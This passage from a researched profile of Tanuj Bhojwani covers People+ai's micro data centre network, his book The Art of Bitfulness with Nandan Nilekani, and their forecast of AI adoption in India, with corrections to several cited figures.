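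Mandi and colleagues acknowledged several further obstacles. Every data centre the government had approved for its own cloud was larger than 1 megawatt. International certificates were expensive. Small centres paid more for capital, partly because lenders had no recognised category for them. Customers also rarely came across small centres.

They replied that small centres would complement large ones. Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it, and a hospital or bank may want the model run nearby, for speed or to keep its data close. Land is cheaper in smaller cities, and a network spread over many of them could keep working through a power failure in Mumbai, which had about half of the country's capacity. They wanted the government to recognise micro data centres as a category and simplify certification. They also predicted that 600 million rupees invested in a small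 centre could return up to three times as much as the same sum in a larger one.

The answer on training is convincing, because most of the uses People+ai cared about only need to run a model. The economic argument is weaker. The paper counts a small centre's lower electricity bill as an advantage, but customers care about the cost of each calculation. It also says small centres generally waste less power on cooling and other overheads. The usual measure divides a site's total electricity use by the amount that reaches the computers, so a perfect score is 1. Google has reported about 1.1 across its large data centres, which leaves a small centre little room to do better.

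The paper recommends "Tier III", an industry grade for reliability, and equates it with 28.8 hours of downtime a year. That is the usual figure for Tier I, the lowest grade. Tier III allows about 1.6 hours, which is much harder for a small operator to achieve.

### What became of the network

No source records a completed transaction on Open Cloud Compute. The timeline in the project's public files stops at June 2024. People+ai left the project out of a later statement of its theses, which summed up its work as "stories, spaces and blueprints". A May 2026 copy of People+ai's home page does not mention the project either. By then People+ai was promoting a "Use Case Adoption Framework" to help AI projects get beyond early pilots.

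A July 2026 copy of People+ai's code page lists six other projects. People+ai says one makes digital addresses from speech or text in local languages, and another searches legal and regulatory documents. A third, the volunteer project JKB, uses voice bots to collect public feedback. Microsoft featured JKB and reported that good user feedback costs organisations hundreds to thousands of rupees, and that bots could cut the cost to under ten rupees a minute.

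The network may have continued under another name or among its partners, but more probably it stalled before it handled regular business. The government had meanwhile tackled part of the shortage itself. According to PIB, the government's press office, the IndiaAI Mission had secured 38,000 GPUs (the chips that run most AI) by October 2025, against a first target of 10,000, and was offering affordable access to them. A start-up that can rent those chips cheaply has less reason to try an unknown data centre in a small city.

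EkStep has moved further into data. In August 2026, it signed an agreement with the Delhi government to make the city's administrative records usable by AI systems, according to Rediff's *Delhi Government Collaborates With EkStep Foundation To Make Administrative Data AI-Ready* (2026).

### Shalini Kapoor and the question of who leads

*AWS APJ chief technologist to leave hyperscaler* (Mathew, 2025) reported in March 2025 that Shalini Kapoor was leaving Amazon Web Services for People+ai. The report relied on unnamed sources, but later evidence supports it. Kapoor had spent 22 years at IBM before she joined Amazon. She already volunteered with EkStep and, according to Amazon's press release, had spoken for Amazon when the two organisations announced a partnership in March 2024.

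Kapoor does not appear to have taken Bhojwani's title. Analytics India Magazine and OpenUK's *Shalini Kapoor* both call her chief strategist for data and AI at EkStep. Her influence on People+ai is visible in its 2026 home page. Her biography describes her focus as easing "frictions for population-scale AI adoption in India", and the page describes People+ai's purpose in almost the same words. Microsoft lists Maruwada as chief executive of "JannkiBaat/Peopleplus/ekstep", which may only reflect his job at the parent foundation.

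The last reliable source to call Bhojwani head of People+ai is The Hard Copy interview, probably from May 2024. Me.sh still lists the title as current. The newest item on its list is a social media post of 17 September, which dates from 2025 or later if the list runs from newest to oldest. But an automated profile may pair an old job title with a new post. The 2026 home page does not name him or any other staff.

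Bhojwani led People+ai from mid-2023 until at least the spring of 2024. No source from 2025 or 2026 reports his departure, a successor or a new job, and it is unclear whether he still leads it.

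## His book, articles and other public writing

Bhojwani's opinions are easier to establish than his present job. However, he wrote both of his best-known works with Nilekani, who is much older and far more famous, and neither work shows who wrote which parts. The interviews they gave together in February 2022 are more useful for identifying Bhojwani's own views, because the published versions label each speaker.

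### The Art of Bitfulness

*The Art of Bitfulness* (Nilekani and Bhojwani, 2022) came out that January as a 236-page hardback from Allen Lane, a Penguin imprint. Nilekani explained its origin on a Prime Venture Partners podcast, *How to Reduce Distractions, Find Focus & Do What Matters* (2022). During the pandemic his whole working day had moved online, and he began inviting people for walks in a park to break the monotony. Bhojwani, who lived nearby, came on a couple of them. Both men were enthusiastic about technology but felt it was taking up too much of their lives. They found that they dealt with it in much the same way, despite an age gap that Gulf News, quoting the book, gives as 34 years.

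Nilekani had already written two large books on policy. In an interview with Ethiraj (2022), *Polarisation Outcome Of Attention Economy*, he said he did not want to write a third because a book about grand strategy is not relevant to most people.

"Bitfulness" joins "bit" and "mindfulness", and the authors define it as being effortlessly mindful of one's technology. Bhojwani told Marik (2022), in *Bitfulness is mindfulness in the digital world*, that this did not mean deleting social media or living without devices. He cares whether people are doing what they meant to do. Someone whose job is social media may reasonably spend eight hours a day on it, but someone who opened a laptop to write and is now answering email has a problem.

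On the podcast, Bhojwani gave away the book's three principles:

- **Mirrors, not windows.** People should use a device to think as well as to look at other things. Before starting a task, Bhojwani writes about it in a note-taking program, and Nilekani uses a paper journal. The extra step slows down the jump from a thought to a tap on the screen.
- **Don't swim upstream.** It is easier to change a device's settings once than to resist its notifications every day. The book separates three modes: "create" for writing and planning, "curate" for reading and watching, and "communicate" for messages.
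- **Define ourselves.** People behave differently with friends, colleagues and strangers, but one WhatsApp account mixes them all together. Separate accounts, numbers and email addresses restore the boundaries.

Nilekani uses a different device for each mode: a laptop that stays in one well-lit place, an iPad and a phone. Bhojwani did not want to buy and charge another gadget, so he set up separate work and play accounts on one laptop and has to choose between them when he logs in. At the time he was using the play account to plan a candle made of LED boards. He put email and WhatsApp on his phone, where hunching over a small screen kept his replies short.

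According to a reader's review on Goodreads, *The Art of Bitfulness* also recommends time blocking, which means reserving calendar time for important tasks, doing them first, and treating the rest of the day as free. For email, Bhojwani advised deleting everything more than a week old and dealing with each new message once, even if the answer is no.

The idea of separate identities seems to be mainly Bhojwani's. Nilekani said he had only a vague notion of it before they worked together, and that Bhojwani had also helped him keep a better journal. Bhojwani credited the idea to people in their early twenties. A friend doing a PhD had opened a second, private account for 20 or 30 people after her thesis adviser followed her first one.

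He was too confident about how much this protects privacy. He told Ethiraj that browsing data more than 60 days old reveals nothing interesting about a person, so anyone who starts now can recover most of their privacy within six months. But older data can still reveal a home address or a long-term illness. Companies can also connect two email addresses through a shared device, phone number or bank card.

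There is little evidence that the method works. Bhojwani said a few people tried it before publication. He said one, a chief executive, stopped looking at Slack during films with his wife and found that their marriage benefited. The book also cites an experiment in which people did better on mental tests when their phones were in another room. Later attempts to repeat that result have had mixed success.

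### The argument about markets

The last part of the book moves from the reader to the industry. Nilekani made most of its argument in the interviews. Early commercial websites had no easy way to take payments, so they sold advertising. People who stayed longer saw more advertisements, and material that made them angry kept them there. The largest services then drew in most of the users, who had little choice but to stay. Someone who loses an evening to short videos is not weak, because a company designed the app to have that effect.

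Bhojwani broadly agrees. He mentioned *Hooked*, Nir Eyal's book on building habit-forming products, as a sign of how openly the industry discusses this. But in Founding Fuel's *How Nandan Nilekani learnt to use tech mindfully* (2022), he added that people also use devices to escape, and compared the situation to a relationship in which both sides keep up a bad pattern. This view is more plausible than blaming the companies alone, and it gives readers something they can do before the market changes.

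The two men want users to be able to switch providers without losing their contacts or data. One way to do this, which Bhojwani calls "adversarial interoperability", is to make products that work with a dominant company's system whether or not the company likes it. His example was the American telephone company AT&T. He said that once other firms made phones that worked on its network, the monopoly ended and phones got better.

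That history leaves out the government's role. A regulator's 1968 ruling gave outsiders the right to connect their equipment, and AT&T stayed dominant until an antitrust settlement broke it up in 1984.

UPI, Nilekani's example, is also mixed evidence. He said the freedom to change apps or banks keeps pressure on providers. Yet two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, have handled more than 80% of UPI payments between them in recent years. People who could move their friends to another social network might also find that it depends on advertising and is designed to take just as much of their attention. Nilekani answered that online payments would gradually reduce this dependence. Bhojwani thought the change could take only a couple of years, since code is easier to rewrite than a city. Nearly five years later, the largest social networks still depend on advertising.

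Nilekani dismissed the idea that cryptocurrency decentralises anything, because a few people own most of the bitcoins and a few exchanges control the trading. Bhojwani agreed that the field was full of scams but was more curious. He mentioned KlimaDAO, a crypto project that bought up carbon credits, as an example of what cryptocurrency might do. He still advised people not to invest in NFTs, digital tokens that record ownership of things such as pictures.

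### What reviewers made of it

In *Against the grain*, Krishna (2022), a senior civil servant, called the book a tour de force and particularly admired its account of India Stack. Gulf News also liked the book but found its formal definition of bitfulness, "awareness-driven environment design and habit change", unclear. In *Prisoners of Our Own Device*, published in India Today, Roy (2022) wrote that the word sounded silly. Roy looked it up, moved on to an air-crash video and then to coffee beans, and forgot about the review. This distraction seems to support the book's diagnosis.

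The harshest criticism of the book comes from readers on Goodreads. One complained in 2023 about unoriginal advice, bragging about Aadhaar and the lack of a bibliography. Another thought the move from personal habits to India Stack felt forced. But 106 of the book's 127 ratings were four or five stars.

The complaint about India Stack is fair, because Aadhaar and UPI do nothing about notifications. They are at best models for a different kind of social network. The missing bibliography matters too. Krishna and Gulf News both repeat the book's figures of 2,617 phone touches a day for an average user and 5,427 for the top tenth. These match a 2016 study by the research company dscout, which followed 94 Android users for five days, so the top tenth was about nine people.

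### "Unlocking India's Potential with AI"

Nilekani and Bhojwani predicted in *Unlocking India's Potential with AI* (IMF, 2023) that by the end of the decade more people would use AI every day in India than in any other country. Their reasons were that India needs AI, is ready for it and will do it. The article appeared in the IMF's magazine, *Finance & Development*.

The need comes from the size and variety of the population. India has 1.4 billion people, with an average age of 28 compared with 44 in Europe. About a quarter cannot read or write, and two Indians chosen at random have a 36% chance of speaking a common language. A person who cannot fill in a welfare form depends on an agent, who may be misinformed or corrupt. With a voice assistant, the applicant could ask about the scheme directly. Nilekani and Bhojwani argued that India often has solutions but struggles to distribute them.

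The 36% figure goes back to the 2011 census, according to the Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre's *Towards transforming the Indian language technology ecosystem* (2024). It must include second languages, because the chance that two people share a mother tongue is only about 22%. That chance is calculated by squaring each language's share of the population and adding the results. Hindi, with about 44%, contributes 0.44², or 19%, and all the other languages together add about three percentage points.

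They also wrote, incorrectly, that India recognises 19,500 dialects with at least 10,000 speakers each. The census collected about 19,500 different names for mother tongues, but after officials grouped them, only 121 languages had that many speakers.

As evidence of readiness, they cited more than 790 million mobile broadband users and the near-universal reach of Aadhaar. UPI was handling over 10 billion payments a month, about 60% of the world's real-time payments. They also described Namma Yatri, a ride-hailing app launched in Bangalore in November 2022 with the auto-rickshaw drivers' union. Drivers pay a flat fee instead of a commission, and the app was arranging nearly 90,000 rides a day.

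Their main evidence that India "will do it" was a government chatbot for PM-Kisan, a scheme that pays cash to landowning farmers. Farmers can ask it aloud whether they are eligible and what has happened to their application or payment. The government launched the chatbot with EkStep in September 2023, and more than 500,000 people used it on the first day. They also cited India's large number of software developers and nearly $250 billion a year in IT exports. The $250 billion figure looks like the whole industry's revenue, because the trade body Nasscom put exports at $194 billion for the year to March 2023.

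Nilekani chairs EkStep and Bhojwani worked for it, so they were citing their own organisation's project. The magazine's author note gave Bhojwani's position, but for Nilekani it listed only Infosys and Aadhaar.

### How the forecast and the chatbot have fared

Use of the chatbot fell after launch day. In 2025 the agriculture ministry reported more than 20,000 questions a day and over nine million since the launch. Even if each first-day user asked only one question, launch day had about 25 times as many. The scheme pays out three times a year and farmers have little reason to ask more often, so the drop does not make the chatbot a failure. But close to 100 million farmers receive the money, so at most about one in 5,000 asks something on a given day. The ministry's totals do not show how many problems the answers solved.

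The forecast runs to the end of the decade. The United States has less than a quarter of India's population, so the serious rival is China. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, second only to the United States. The Chinese figure covers all generative AI services, Altman's covers only ChatGPT, and neither counts daily users, but China was probably still ahead. The two countries have similar populations, so India would only have to match China's rate of use to draw level.

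Identity and payment systems may not have much to do with it. People can use ChatGPT without Aadhaar or UPI, though they need a phone and affordable data. In late 2025 OpenAI gave Indian users a free year of its cheapest paid plan, and the telecoms company Jio gave many customers free access to Google's Gemini. Those offers probably did more to increase daily use than any public infrastructure, although UPI will make it easier to charge people later. The argument is stronger for services such as the PM-Kisan chatbot, which has to identify users and find their payments.

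Language is a bigger difficulty, because the variety of languages that makes voice assistants useful in India also makes them hard to build. Telangana Today reports that Bodo, Dogri and Santali have almost no usable digital training data. Shaastra, a magazine from IIT Madras, gives the example of *Hari ba subzi*, a dish that every Ho speaker knows. When asked for the recipe, an AI model treats the name as a misspelling and explains how to make a vegetable stir-fry.

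Companies are working on this problem. Anthropic had just improved its model in ten Indian languages when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the issue with Nilekani at the India AI Impact Summit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *In India, Language Is AI's Next Infrastructure Challenge*. Still, many of the people who most need an assistant, by Nilekani and Bhojwani's argument, will be among the last to get one that understands them.

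The India Forum's *Digital India's Excluded Millions*, a review of a book of essays, raises the different objection that officials treat a digital service as delivered even if it reached no one. A chatbot can tell a farmer that a payment failed, but someone in an office still has to correct the record.

Bhojwani later gave The Hard Copy the same three reasons for his "use case capital" prediction, in nearly the same words, so they can safely be attributed to him as well as to Nilekani.

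### Talks, blog posts and writing with AI

Bhojwani's other public work is scattered, and much of it promoted the book:

- **iSPIRT blog, about 2017 to 2020:** four signed posts, on subjects including data sharing, drone permissions and lockdown travel passes.
- **Founding Fuel, February 2022:** a live conversation with Nilekani on Twitter about the attention economy and cryptocurrency.
- **Press and podcast interviews, February 2022:** My Kolkata on the 8th, BOOM on the 11th and Prime Venture Partners on the 22nd, all with Nilekani.
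- **Jaipur Literature Festival, 2023:** a session with Nilekani and Anirudh Suri, which the festival's podcast released as Jaipur Bytes' *The Art of Bitfulness*.
- **Undated book discussions:** a webinar with Nitin Pai, Takshashila Institution's *#BookLounge*, and an event with Pramath Raj Sinha, Ashoka University's *Navigating Balance in the Digital Age*. Nilekani took part in both.
- **"What's The Point of Indic AI?":** a talk on AI in Indian languages, whose date is not established.

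He does not seem to have written regularly for newspapers.

When The Hard Copy asked him how AI would affect writing, he said he would not write another book, but would use AI liberally if he had to write one. He thought it "reductive" to see AI as something that writes for people. He valued never having to start from a blank page or think alone.

This is an odd position for Bhojwani, because *The Art of Bitfulness*, which he co-wrote, recommends writing as a way for people to slow down and work out what they think. A chatbot that fills the blank page takes away some of that benefit. It could still be a mirror in Bhojwani's sense if the writer wrote the first draft and used the chatbot to question it.
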